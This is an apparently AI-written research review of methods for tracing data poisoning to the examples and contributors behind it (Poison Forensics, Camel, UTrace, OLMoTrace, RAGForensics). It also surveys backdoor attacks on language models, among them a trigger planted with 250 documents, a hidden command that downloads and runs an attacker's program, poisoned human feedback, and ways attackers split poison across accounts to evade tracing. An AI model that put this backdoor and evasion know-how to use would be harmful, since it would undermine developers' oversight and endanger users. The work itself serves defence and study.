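In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) proposed what they believed was the first method for tracing a misclassification back to the poisoned examples that caused it. The method removes examples in groups, because a backdoor usually depends on many poisoned examples and removing only one has little effect. An older technique, the influence function, estimates the effect of each example separately. When Shan and colleagues tried it on a BadNets attack, its precision (the share of accused examples that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples it found) were both below 69%.

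An investigator using Poison Forensics starts with all the training data under suspicion and repeats four steps:

1. For every remaining example, calculate the gradient that would make the model forget it, using only the parameters of the last layer.
2. Sort the examples into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. Unlearn one of the clusters. This means training the original model a little further, until it treats all classes as equally likely for the examples in that cluster but keeps its answers for the rest of the training data.
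4. Give the new model the misclassified input. If it is at least as confident in the false label as the original model was, discard the cluster as innocent. Otherwise, test the other cluster.

The search ends when the investigator can't divide or discard anything more. The examples that remain are the suspects.

The difference in step 4 can be very large. In a BadNets test on CIFAR-10, the model's confidence in the false label, as implied by the average losses, was about 91% before unlearning. It rose to about 98% after an innocent cluster was unlearned, because the poison then made up a larger share of the remaining data. It fell to about 0.1% after a poisoned cluster was unlearned.

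Shan and colleagues proved an idealised version of this rule. If removing a cluster doesn't make the model worse at the attacker's task, the remaining data must contain at least as large a share of poison as before. The removed cluster may still contain some poison: if 10% of the training data is poisoned, the theorem allows the investigator to discard a cluster in which 5% is poisoned. In the experiments, however, the discarded clusters contained no poisoned data.

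The tests covered six attacks, with 1,000 misclassified inputs for each combination of attack and dataset. Some were clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned example has a correct label. Two of these, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew, make the model misclassify one particular image without a trigger. These are some of the results:

| Attack | Data | Labels of the poison | Precision | Recall |
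|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | False | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Glasses as a trigger | Photographs of faces | False | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | Correct | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | Correct | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Malware backdoor | Features of Windows programs | Correct | 99.2% | 98.2% |

The poisoned examples that the method missed seem to have done little harm. In the test with glasses, leaving out those photographs lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for the same number of poisoned photographs chosen at random.

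Existing defences were much less reliable when Shan and colleagues adapted them for tracing. One of them, Spectral Signature, had a precision of 95.3% on the BadNets attack but only 2.1% on the malware backdoor.

High precision in flagging poisoned examples does not guarantee high precision in accusing contributors. In the CIFAR-10 BadNets test, about 5,000 training images were poisoned. The reported rates imply that the method flagged about 4,970 images, of which about 25 were clean. If those 25 came from different contributors, an investigator who accused everyone with a flagged image would accuse up to 25 innocent people. Requiring a minimum number of flagged images per contributor would protect most of them, but a large coalition could stay below the minimum by having each member submit only a few poisoned images. Shan and colleagues did not test a rule for turning flagged examples into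 accusations.

Their method can also identify errors that poison didn't cause. An ordinary mistake depends on the training data as a whole, so unlearning either of the first two clusters tends to change it. If the investigator can't discard either cluster, the search stops without an accusation. This worked for all 500 ordinary mistakes they tried, and for 2,000 inputs that an attacker had altered to fool a clean model. With only 500 ordinary mistakes tested, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, which could matter to a service that investigates many complaints.

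### Attackers who know about the clustering

Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the tracing worked and could read all the training data. The next table shows some results for a face recognition model with a trigger:

| Attackers' strategy | Attack success | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt to hide | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Make the poison's gradients resemble those of honest data | 28.3% | 95.9% | 96.7% |
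| Add 10,000 harmless images to fill the gap between the clusters | 21.0% | 94.1% | 98.7% |
| Push the poison into two separate clusters | 97.1% | 97.3% | 96.9% |

The first two ways of hiding ruined the attack before they did much to hinder the tracing. Splitting the poison weakened the attack very little, but it didn't do much to hide it either. There was a limit to how far apart the two halves could be moved, which Shan and colleagues attribute to the halves' common trigger and goal. Combining two triggers in one input also failed, because both sets of poison taught the model the same false label and ended up in the same cluster.

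The clustering helps trace coalitions because it ignores who supplied each example. When several contributors hold the same poison, the investigator tends to unlearn all of it at once. Precision stayed above 95% and recall above 92% even when the attackers supplied half the training data.

However, the investigator needs direct access to that data. When the data is confidential, the servers have to do the clustering under encryption. Rose and colleagues think this would take too much computation, because every round would have to process the whole training set to avoid revealing which examples are still under suspicion.

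### Removing one contributor at a time

*Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning* (Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues, 2022) describes Camel, a system for tracing contributors in confidential training. Camel approximately unlearns all of one contributor's data at a time and checks whether the new model still makes the reported mistake. If the mistake disappears, that contributor is a suspect. Ten contributors require only ten tests, and nobody has to look at individual examples.

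In exact removal, the servers retrain the model from scratch without one person's data. Duplicated poison is hardest to trace with this method because another colluder's copies still create the backdoor.

Rose and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. Write L(θ; D) for the average loss of a model with parameters θ on data D. Let Θ₁ be the set of models with the lowest possible loss on the clean data, and Θ₂ the set with the lowest possible loss on the poisoned data. Now mix the two kinds of data, with a share a of clean data and 1 − a of poison. If at least one model belongs to both sets, then for every a strictly between 0 and 1,

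argmin_θ [a · L(θ; clean) + (1 − a) · L(θ; poison)] = Θ₁ ∩ Θ₂.

The best models for the mixture are exactly those that fit each kind of data as well as possible, whatever the proportions. Such a model has the lowest possible value for each of the two terms. Any other model has a higher value for at least one of them, and therefore a higher total.

Suppose there are ten contributors, eight with the same clean dataset and two with the same poisoned one. The clean share is 8/10. Removing one poisoner raises it to 8/9, and removing an honest contributor lowers it to 7/9. The best models are the same in all three cases, and all of them have the backdoor. A model without the backdoor can be among the best only when the servers remove both poisoners, which raises the clean share to 1.

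The condition that one model can fit both kinds of data is realistic for many backdoors. If no honest image contains the trigger, a large enough network can learn to give the false label when the trigger is present and the right label when it isn't. The condition fails if honest contributors have correctly labelled images with the trigger, because similar images then have different labels in the two kinds of data. In that case the result depends on the proportions of each kind, and removing one poisoner may be enough to change it.

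The theorem also assumes that training finds one of the best possible models, which real training rarely does. But Lin and colleagues found the same effect in practice when they removed 25 of 50 poisoned CIFAR-10 images without weakening the backdoor. If two contributors had each supplied half of the poisoned images, exact removal would probably have cleared them both.

An investigator could remove several contributors at once, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten contributors form 210 groups of four. Lin and colleagues' random subsets avoid this problem because many of them leave out most of the coalition, but they require training far more than ten models.

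### Why approximate unlearning can still work

Camel is less vulnerable to duplicated poison than exact removal is. Its approximate unlearning trains the model to treat all classes as equally likely on a contributor's data, rather than returning the model to the state it would have been in without that data. If the data includes images with the trigger, this training directly counteracts what the model learned about the trigger from the other colluders' images.

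Rose and colleagues calculated the size of this effect in a simplified setting in which no honest image contains the trigger. Suppose c colluders hold equal amounts of the same poison, and the model gives the false label with probability q. If K is the number of classes, unlearning one colluder's data changes this probability to

q + (1/c)(1/K − q),

while unlearning an honest contributor's data leaves it at q. With ten classes, four colluders and a q of 99.9%, unlearning one colluder reduces the probability to about 77%. The model still gives the false label, so a test that only checked for the mistake would clear all four. But the loss rises from 0.001 to about 0.26, and an investigator who compares losses can see the difference clearly.

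The signal is much weaker when the model is less sure of the false label. If q is 30%, unlearning the data of one of the four colluders lowers q only to 25% and raises the loss by about 15%. In a real network, unlearning an honest contributor's data could easily cause changes of that size.

Rose and colleagues used this weakness to design attacks against unlearning. Some of their poison made the model less confident in the false label, and some made honest contributors look suspicious when the servers unlearned their data. In the most effective attack on CIFAR-10, unlearning caught the one guilty contributor among ten in only 0.6% of cases. The average of one divided by the guilty contributor's rank was 0.315, compared with 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.293 for a random one.

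Poison Forensics uses the same kind of unlearning, but on clusters instead of contributors. Rose and colleagues did not test these attacks against it.

### Scoring contributors by their gradients

Rose and colleagues propose UTrace, a system that builds on GAS (gradient aggregated similarity), a score for individual examples that Hammoudeh and Lowd introduced in 2022. UTrace doesn't remove any data.

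GAS applies the approximation behind FLForensics to one example at a time. If z is a training example and ẑ is the misclassified input with the attacker's false label, a training step on z with learning rate η changes the loss on ẑ by approximately

−η ∇ℓ(θ; z) · ∇ℓ(θ; ẑ).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning z makes the false label more likely. Adding up the products η ∇ℓ(θ; z) · ∇ℓ(θ; ẑ) over training gives a score for z, but this score favours examples with long gradients. Poisoned examples often have short ones, because the network learns a simple trigger quickly and then makes hardly any errors on it. GAS corrects for this by dividing by the lengths of both gradients, which leaves the cosine of the angle between them:

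I(z, ẑ) = Σ_t η_t · cos(∇ℓ(θ_t; z), ∇ℓ(θ_t; ẑ)).

The sum covers a set of checkpoints, the versions of the model that the servers saved during training.

The next step is to turn scores for examples into a score for each contributor. A simple average over all of a person's data would hide small amounts of poison. If a contributor has 5,000 images, of which 50 are poisoned and score 0.8 while the rest average zero, the overall average is only 0.008. UTrace therefore uses only the k highest scores:

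s_i = (1/k) × the sum of the k highest scores I(z, ẑ) among contributor i's examples.

With k = 32, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, the contributor in this example scores 0.8. FLForensics can't select examples this way because it has only one combined update from each client per saved round.

Duplicates don't weaken the score. At any given checkpoint, the gradient of an image depends only on the image, its label and the model's parameters, so it stays the same however many other contributors hold copies. If two people supply the same poisoned images, both get the same high score. (Extra copies do change how the model develops, and therefore the checkpoints, but nobody's poison stands in for anyone else's as it does in a removal test.)

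A coalition could still lower its members' scores by giving each of them fewer than k poisoned examples. If 20 colluders shared 500 poisoned images, each would have about 25, so the top 32 would include a few ordinary images. The CIFAR-10 tests did not cover this case, as the smallest average share was 125 images per guilty contributor.

Choosing k is also difficult because the best value depends on the attack, which an investigator doesn't know in advance. With four guilty contributors in the BadNets attack, UTrace caught nearly all of them when k was 32 but less than 40% when it was 64. For another attack, the best value was 256. Rose and colleagues explain that a large k lets unpoisoned images dilute the score, but this can't fully explain the BadNets result, because each guilty contributor had about 625 poisoned images.

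### A record that replaces the data

UTrace must also work after contributors have deleted their data or become unreachable, so the servers calculate the gradients during training and save a compressed version.

They keep only the gradients of the last layer or two, and multiply each one by a random matrix G that shortens it. For CIFAR-10 the result has 64 numbers. The entries of G are random in such a way that, on average, the product of two shortened gradients equals the product of the originals:

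E[(Gu) · (Gv)] = u · v.

For two unrelated gradients of length 1, the typical error is about 1/√64, or 0.125. That would be too large for a single comparison, but UTrace uses 50 checkpoints with a new random matrix for each, so the errors partly cancel. If all checkpoints counted equally, the average would have an error of about 0.018. The full record for 50,000 images contains 160 million numbers, or about 640 MB at four bytes each.

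Doing this under encryption is slow. For CIFAR-10 on a local network, UTrace took 374 hours to prepare the record if the servers could be trusted to follow the protocol, and 1,372 hours with protection against servers that cheat. Camel took 696 and 2,734 hours, respectively. Camel is faster once the record is ready. With protection against cheating, it tested a misclassified input in 27 seconds, while UTrace took about three to four minutes. Over a simulated long-distance connection, the same protection raised UTrace's time to more than six hours.

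UTrace gets part of its speed from a shortcut in which the servers first pick 512 candidates from each contributor using dot products of gradients, which are quick to calculate, and then calculate cosines only for those. The shortcut failed on film reviews because it didn't pick the poisoned ones, so Rose and colleagues had to use the full calculation there.

The servers must also choose the checkpoints before anyone knows about the attack. UTrace spaces them evenly over training, which might work badly if the model learns the backdoor very early or very late.

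### Results with ten contributors

In the main experiment, Rose and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among ten contributors with almost the same mix of classes and spread the poison at random among one to four of them. To set the threshold for accusations, they trained models on clean data and scored ordinary mistakes. They chose a value at which each innocent contributor would be falsely accused in about 0.1% of these cases, or roughly one false accusation per 100 ordinary mistakes if all ten were innocent.

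They tried BadNets and three other attacks. The subpopulation attack has no trigger, and puts false labels on images that resemble a small group chosen by the attacker. Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent use correct labels and make only slight changes to the images. Witches' Brew targets a single image, while Sleeper Agent plants a backdoor. The table gives the true positive rate, the share of guilty contributors who passed the threshold:

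| Attack | Poisoned images in total | UTrace, one guilty | UTrace, four guilty | Unlearning, one guilty | Unlearning, four guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2,500 | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Subpopulation | 1,000 | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Witches' Brew | 500 | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent | 500 | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

Unlearning identified more of the Sleeper Agent contributors than UTrace did, and it performed better against a single contributor in the subpopulation attack. It also had a perfect result for BadNets, but with one guilty contributor it wrongly flagged 2.5% of the innocent ones, about 25 times the intended rate. The model's loss on the triggered input was so low that unlearning honest data could change it by several orders of magnitude. UTrace flagged at most 0.02% of innocent contributors in the BadNets tests.

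UTrace's advantage was clearest against the poison designed to defeat unlearning. In the attack that left unlearning with a rate of 0.6%, UTrace caught 99.8% of single guilty contributors and 90.0% when there were four. But nobody in these experiments tried to evade UTrace, whereas Shan and colleagues tested attackers who knew about their method. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that poison might change the network's earlier layers in a way that only indirectly supports the false label, so that the poison's gradients don't match those of the attack.

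UTrace's results get worse in every row as the number of guilty contributors rises, even though duplicates don't dilute the score. This may be partly because it looks for contributors who stand out from the others, and each guilty one stands out less when four out of ten hold poison. The total amount of poison also stayed the same, so each of the four held only a quarter as much as a single guilty contributor would.

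When eight of 20 contributors were guilty, UTrace caught 43.2% of the guilty ones in the BadNets attack and 60.2% in the subpopulation attack. Compared with four guilty contributors out of ten, which is the same proportion, tracing was much harder for one attack and easier for the other. The rate of false accusations also exceeded the 0.1% target in some tests, reaching 0.4% in the subpopulation attack with two guilty contributors.

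Setting a threshold outside the laboratory would be harder. The 0.1% rate came from models that Rose and colleagues knew to be clean, and a model owner investigating an attack may have no such models. An honest contributor with a very large dataset is also more likely to have 32 images that resemble the attack by chance, and one with unusual data may have many more. Contributors in the experiment had near-identical mixes of classes, so this second problem was unlikely to appear.

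### A guilty name at the top and no accusation

In the Witches' Brew trials with four guilty contributors, none of the four passed the threshold, yet the highest-ranked contributor was always guilty. This is possible because the ranking compares contributors' scores for the same misclassified input, while the threshold comes from other inputs and other models. Suppose the highest guilty score is 0.30, no honest contributor scores above 0.25, and ordinary mistakes sometimes produce scores of 0.40. A threshold of 0.45 avoids accusing honest contributors over ordinary mistakes, but it also misses every guilty contributor.

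An investigator who knew that someone had poisoned the model could accuse the data owner at the top of the list. That would meet the aim of fingerprinting codes, which is to find one colluder. But every ranking has someone at the top, even when the model has only made an ordinary mistake, so this rule would always accuse someone.

The evidence for the ranking is also limited. The true positive rates for Witches' Brew are consistent with only 24 trials per coalition size. If so, a perfect record at the top of the ranking is compatible with an error rate of about 12%, and the true rate behind the table's 50% could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

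### Why correct labels can hide the poison

A calculation for the last layer of a classifier, the only one UTrace used for CIFAR-10, helps to explain why clean-label attacks are difficult. An example's gradient there is the product of two parts. One is the error, which is the difference between the probabilities the model gives and the label. The other is the features, the numbers that the earlier layers calculate from the image. The cosine between a training example and the attack input therefore splits into two factors:

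cosine of gradients = cosine of errors × cosine of features.

Suppose the attacker's target label is "dog" and a ten-class model still assigns every class the same probability. The first factor is 1 for every training image labeled "dog" and −1/9 for every other image. An unpoisoned photograph of a dog gets the same value as a poisoned image labeled "dog", so only their features distinguish them.

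In a BadNets attack, the features of poisoned images differ greatly from those of honest images with the same label. A poisoned image labeled "dog" might show a cat with a bright square, as does the attack input, while honest pictures of dogs have neither. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images are real pictures of dogs with small changes. Witches' Brew changed no pixel value by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Such small changes can move the features of the poisoned images only a limited distance from those of honest dog pictures towards those of the attack input.

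Witches' Brew makes the gradients of the poisoned images match that of the target image. UTrace measures this same property, which probably explains why the guilty contributors rank so highly. The small changes to the images put these contributors slightly ahead of the others, but don't push their scores beyond the range of ordinary mistakes.

Tracing can still work well when the poisoned data has correct labels. Rose and colleagues also tested a clean-label backdoor in a malware detector, in which the attackers used the program features that mattered most to the model. UTrace caught all the guilty contributors when there were up to three, and 98.4% when there were four. It did far worse against a backdoor in the same detector that used false labels and randomly chosen features, catching 32.8% when there was one guilty contributor and 1.6% when there were four. Rose and colleagues suggest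 that important features affect the gradients more strongly.

Poison Forensics found 96.8% of the poisoned images in its Witches' Brew test, which seems to conflict with UTrace's results. The two tests are hard to compare because they used different networks and were designed to answer different questions. Shan and colleagues could examine all the poisoned images together, including those from different contributors, and did not need a threshold for accusing a person. Their result still suggests that clean-label poison leaves evidence that UTrace misses, at least when the investigator can see the data.

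More recent work still traces examples instead of people. *PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues) groups training images by their features and flags those closest to the misclassified image. It reports 99% precision and 95% recall against Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, about the same as Poison Forensics. Bullseye Polytope surrounds its target with poisoned images in feature space, so distance is a natural way to find them. The paper tests no other attack, and other kinds of clean-label poison may not lie so close to the target.

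Rose and colleagues suggest that investigators may need several misclassified inputs to trace clean-label attacks. Using several inputs could help with Sleeper Agent, because its trigger works on many images and the guilty contributors' scores should be high for all of them. It is less likely to help with Witches' Brew, which causes the model to misclassify only one chosen image.

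## Language models trained on web text and human feedback

UTrace's experiments involved at most 20 data owners, each with thousands of labelled images. A large language model learns from far more people, most of whom don't know they are contributors. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from the web. They then post-train it on example conversations and human judgements of its answers. Attackers can supply data at either stage.

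### Contributors on the open web

Contributors to pretraining data include website owners, Wikipedia editors, programmers who publish code, and people who comment on other people's pages. In post-training, paid annotators write prompts and judge answers, and some developers also use ratings from ordinary users.

A web document's address may lead an investigator to the site's owner when someone else posted the poisoned text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied attackers who post poisoned comments on other people's websites. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and replaced existing comments with their own text. They then applied the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3, an open training corpus. About 3.4% of pages had comments. Of the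 inserted comments, 71.9% survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the pages that still contained them passed the filters. At these rates, inserted comments would reach the training data through 0.13% of all pages, about twice the share of Dolma 3's documents that come from Wikipedia.

At these rates, an attacker would have to post on about 6,300 pages that accept comments to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. Those documents could have 250 different addresses, all belonging to innocent site owners. In that case, an investigator who grouped the documents by address, as Lin and colleagues did with photographs, would identify the site owners instead of the attacker, even if the grouping were perfect.

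Site owners can also supply bad data themselves. Some use Nepenthes, a tool that leads AI crawlers into a maze of worthless pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that Common Crawl captured 53 pages from one such maze in 2025, and that one of them entered FineWeb, a huge public training corpus. The capture times matched to the second, which confirmed that the FineWeb document came from that particular page.

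### 250 poisoned documents

The amount of poison an attack needs determines how many contributors can share the work. Researchers used to express this amount as a percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than the percentage. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

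They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard estimate of the most efficient amount, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

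Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

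The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Two other experiments gave similar results. In one, the trigger made an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and the share of poisoned data varied from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. In the other, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

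The backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100, which matters for tracing when the documents come from many accounts. If 250 accounts supply one document each, no account can plant the backdoor alone, so the independence assumption in Qiao and colleagues' method is false. Removing one account's document would leave 249, and in the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models, the gibberish began to appear after about 100 to 125. The backdoor would therefore almost certainly survive each removal, and the test would clear every account.

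The pretraining experiments covered only simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

### Backdoors that need more poison

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more dangerous backdoor. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then post-trained them on clean data to carry out tasks by writing computer commands. Whenever a request mentioned a file path containing "anthropic", the model was meant to write a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. The most effective poison described this rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about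 a routine software fix.

When poison made up 0.1% of the text, or roughly 500,000 documents, the largest model wrote the command in about 51% of attempts. It wrote the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed in all five runs.

However, these documents were short. By the reported percentages, 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. It took about 2,500 to reach a similar amount of text. The best result with that many, once post-training was complete, was 1.7% of requests in 32 attempts, using a string of rare characters as the trigger. Even with similar amounts of text, then, this backdoor was much harder to plant than gibberish. (Hu and colleagues write that the earlier study had shown its backdoors surviving post-training, but Souly and colleagues say they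 did not assess this.)

*SilentCall* (2026) supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make a 4-billion-parameter model use software tools in ways hidden from the user. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Near the boundary, the result depended on the random numbers used in training, so an investigator could find the backdoor in one model but not in another trained on the same contributors' data.

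The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues' attack worked better on larger models. Graf and colleagues used poisoned text to make models favour one company over another, and fine-tuning removed more of the effect from larger models. In their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, poison making up 0.1% of the text shifted preferences by 19 percentage points before fine-tuning but only 2.6 points afterwards. A harmful backdoor that has to survive post-training may therefore need far more than 250 documents, which could require a larger coalition.

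### Poisoned human feedback

Annotators influence a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They compare two answers to a prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied annotators who write harmful prompts ending in the word SUDO and choose the more harmful answer. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or about 212, reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 75% to 44% on prompts with the trigger. Getting the backdoor into the finished language model was much harder and required poisoning about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. In the final stage of training, the language model writes new answers and the reward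 model scores them, so the attackers can't choose the answers or label them directly.

These are shares of comparisons, not of annotators. If all annotators make the same number of comparisons and the colluders poison all of theirs, the full attack needs 5% of the annotators. If the colluders poison only a quarter of theirs to avoid attention, it needs 20%. In MultiPref, a public dataset used in *RE-PO* (2025), 5% of the 227 annotators would be about 11 people.

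Later estimates of how much poisoned data an attack needs vary, partly because the attacks and training methods differ. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found that 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor that made a reward model favour answers mentioning a chosen name. *SAFER* (2025) cites an attack that needed to poison only 0.5% of the data to compromise direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. But *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis suggesting that attackers who add their own comparisons may need to add many.

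*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker is an annotator who can only change which answer is preferred. This annotator can't add a trigger word, so a backdoor would have to rely on something already in the prompts.

Some newer training methods don't use human comparisons. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that group relative policy optimisation can score answers by fixed rules, which leaves no outside preferences to poison. The method can still be vulnerable if untrusted computers generate the answers.

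Annotators should be easier to trace than people who comment on websites, because a developer can record who made each comparison. *RE-PO* estimates each annotator's reliability and gives less weight to those who seem unreliable, but it is meant to handle honest errors and disagreements. A poisoner who judged dishonestly only when a prompt contained the trigger could look very reliable, and an honest annotator with unusual opinions might look less so.

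### What a fingerprinting code would cost

In principle, a model owner could use coded training to trace 250 accounts that supply one document each. With a million contributors and a 1% chance of any false accusation, the length formula for Tardos's code gives

4.93 × 250² × ln(1,000,000/0.01) ≈ 5.7 million models.

This is arithmetic, not a published result. It depends on several assumptions:

- the coalition has at most 250 accounts;
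- the backdoor obeys the marking assumption;
- innocent contributors' data has no effect on the backdoor;
- the investigator knows the trigger and can test every model with it;
- the estimate for large coalitions is accurate. (The constant proven for every coalition size raises the number to about 27 million.)

Each model would use half the data on average, so training them all would take as much computation as about 2.8 million ordinary training runs. Graf and colleagues took about nine hours to train their 1.3-billion-parameter model on four servers with H100 chips. At that rate, 2.8 million runs would take the same servers about 2,900 years.

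The number of models needed is this high mainly because the coalition is large. If a single account had supplied all 250 documents, 20 models could be enough in the ideal case, because 20 yes-or-no results can distinguish a million accounts. If the attacker instead spreads the documents across 250 accounts, the number rises from 20 to millions.

An owner who knew how the backdoor responds to missing documents would need fewer models. The backdoor plausibly appears whenever a model's training data includes more than half the coalition, since 100 documents failed and 250 worked. The limit from *Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing* would then be about 11,000 models, still far too many to pretrain.

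For human feedback, the same formula gives a smaller number, about 6,000 models for 11 colluders among 227 annotators. An investigator could test only the reward models, since Rando and Tramèr's backdoor appeared in them with a tenth of the poison it needed in the finished language models. This would avoid the reinforcement learning stage, but training 6,000 reward models would still be expensive.

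### Searching the training text

An investigator who knows the trigger can search the training text for it, and so may not need a code. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presented a system that traces a language model's output back to trillions of training tokens. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), the system looks for long word-for-word matches and ranks the documents that contain them. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted by the words that start there. Because the list is sorted, each step of a search halves the part that remains, so searching a trillion positions takes about 40 steps.

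The size of the coalition makes no difference to this kind of search. All 250 of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents contain the same trigger, so a search for it would find them all, however many accounts had posted them. Searching for the model's output would be useless, because that output is random gibberish. The output is more useful for tracing Hu and colleagues' attack, because it is a command that includes the web address of the attacker's program.

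Finding the trigger in a document does not show that the document affected the model. A legitimate article about the attack would also contain the trigger. If the trigger is as ordinary as a company's name in a file path, most matching documents could be unrelated to the attack.

Small changes to the text can also defeat an exact search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Renaming broke long matches into short ones that many documents shared. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's score for ranking the true source was about 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method's.

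Developers may cause the same problem themselves if they use a model to rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed unnatural strings but kept about two-thirds of the poisoned claims meant to change a model's beliefs. The surviving claims could still influence the model, but their new wording might not match the original pages. Souly and colleagues also describe an attack by other researchers in which a model learns to respond to a prompt that never appears in its training text.

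### Gradients at the scale of pretraining

Methods based on gradients don't need matching words. An influence function estimates how the model's loss on an output ẑ would change if a training document z had slightly more or less weight. The estimate is proportional to

∇ℓ(ẑ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For a model with 13 billion parameters, H has about 1.7 × 10²⁰ entries, so any practical method has to approximate it. UTrace's gradient score avoids the problem by leaving H out.

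Both methods require a gradient for every document, and calculating one takes about as much computation as training on that document once. Hu and colleagues' models went through their pretraining text only once, so calculating all the gradients for such a model at one checkpoint would take about as much computation as pretraining it. UTrace's 50 checkpoints would take as much as 50 pretraining runs, which is a lot of computation but much less than training millions of models.

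Accuracy is likely to be a bigger problem. Influence functions already did poorly in Shan and colleagues' test on a small image classifier. UTrace's averaging can't smooth out chance effects here, because an account with one document has only one score. At its target false-positive rate of 0.1% per person, UTrace would wrongly flag about 1,000 of a million contributors, even if it caught all 250 colluders.

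### Poison in retrieval systems

Poison is easier to trace in a database that the model draws on than in the model's parameters. Retrieval-augmented generation systems search a collection of documents for material relevant to a question and add it to the prompt. An attacker can put false texts in the collection without affecting the model's training.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes RAGForensics, a system for finding the texts that caused a wrong answer. It retrieves the texts most relevant to the question, identifies and removes those responsible for the error, and repeats until no poisoned texts remain among the top results. Repetition helps against colluding contributors. If 20 accounts supply the same false claim and the system retrieves five texts at a time, removing the first five brings up others.

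An investigator can read the suspicious texts in the prompt, and the database they came from may record who added them. This does not help with a backdoor planted during training, because the poisoned documents are not in the prompt.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Searching by content works only if the poisoned data has some visible connection to the behaviour it causes. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that data can change a model's behaviour without such a connection, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their experiment. They prompted a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on these numbers sometimes became obsessed with cats too, although the numbers contained no mention of them. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and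 also appeared in a smaller open model.

If a coalition supplied such numbers, neither a search for cats nor a person reading the data would find anything. Gradient methods might still detect the effect, because they measure how an example changes the model. But even if they identified the data responsible, its supplier might be innocent, since someone who used a model to generate training data could pass on a trait without knowing the model had it.

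The threat may be limited in scope. As its title indicates, the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. If so, subliminal learning may not affect ordinary pretraining. The cat experiment also passed on a general preference rather than a behaviour that appears only with a trigger.

### From documents to people

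OLMoTrace and RAGForensics trace outputs to documents, not to contributors. The experiments that did trace poisoned text to contributors, such as Lin and colleagues' test with Amazon reviewers, used text classifiers instead of large language models. Those results don't show whether any method could find 250 accounts with one document each among a million.

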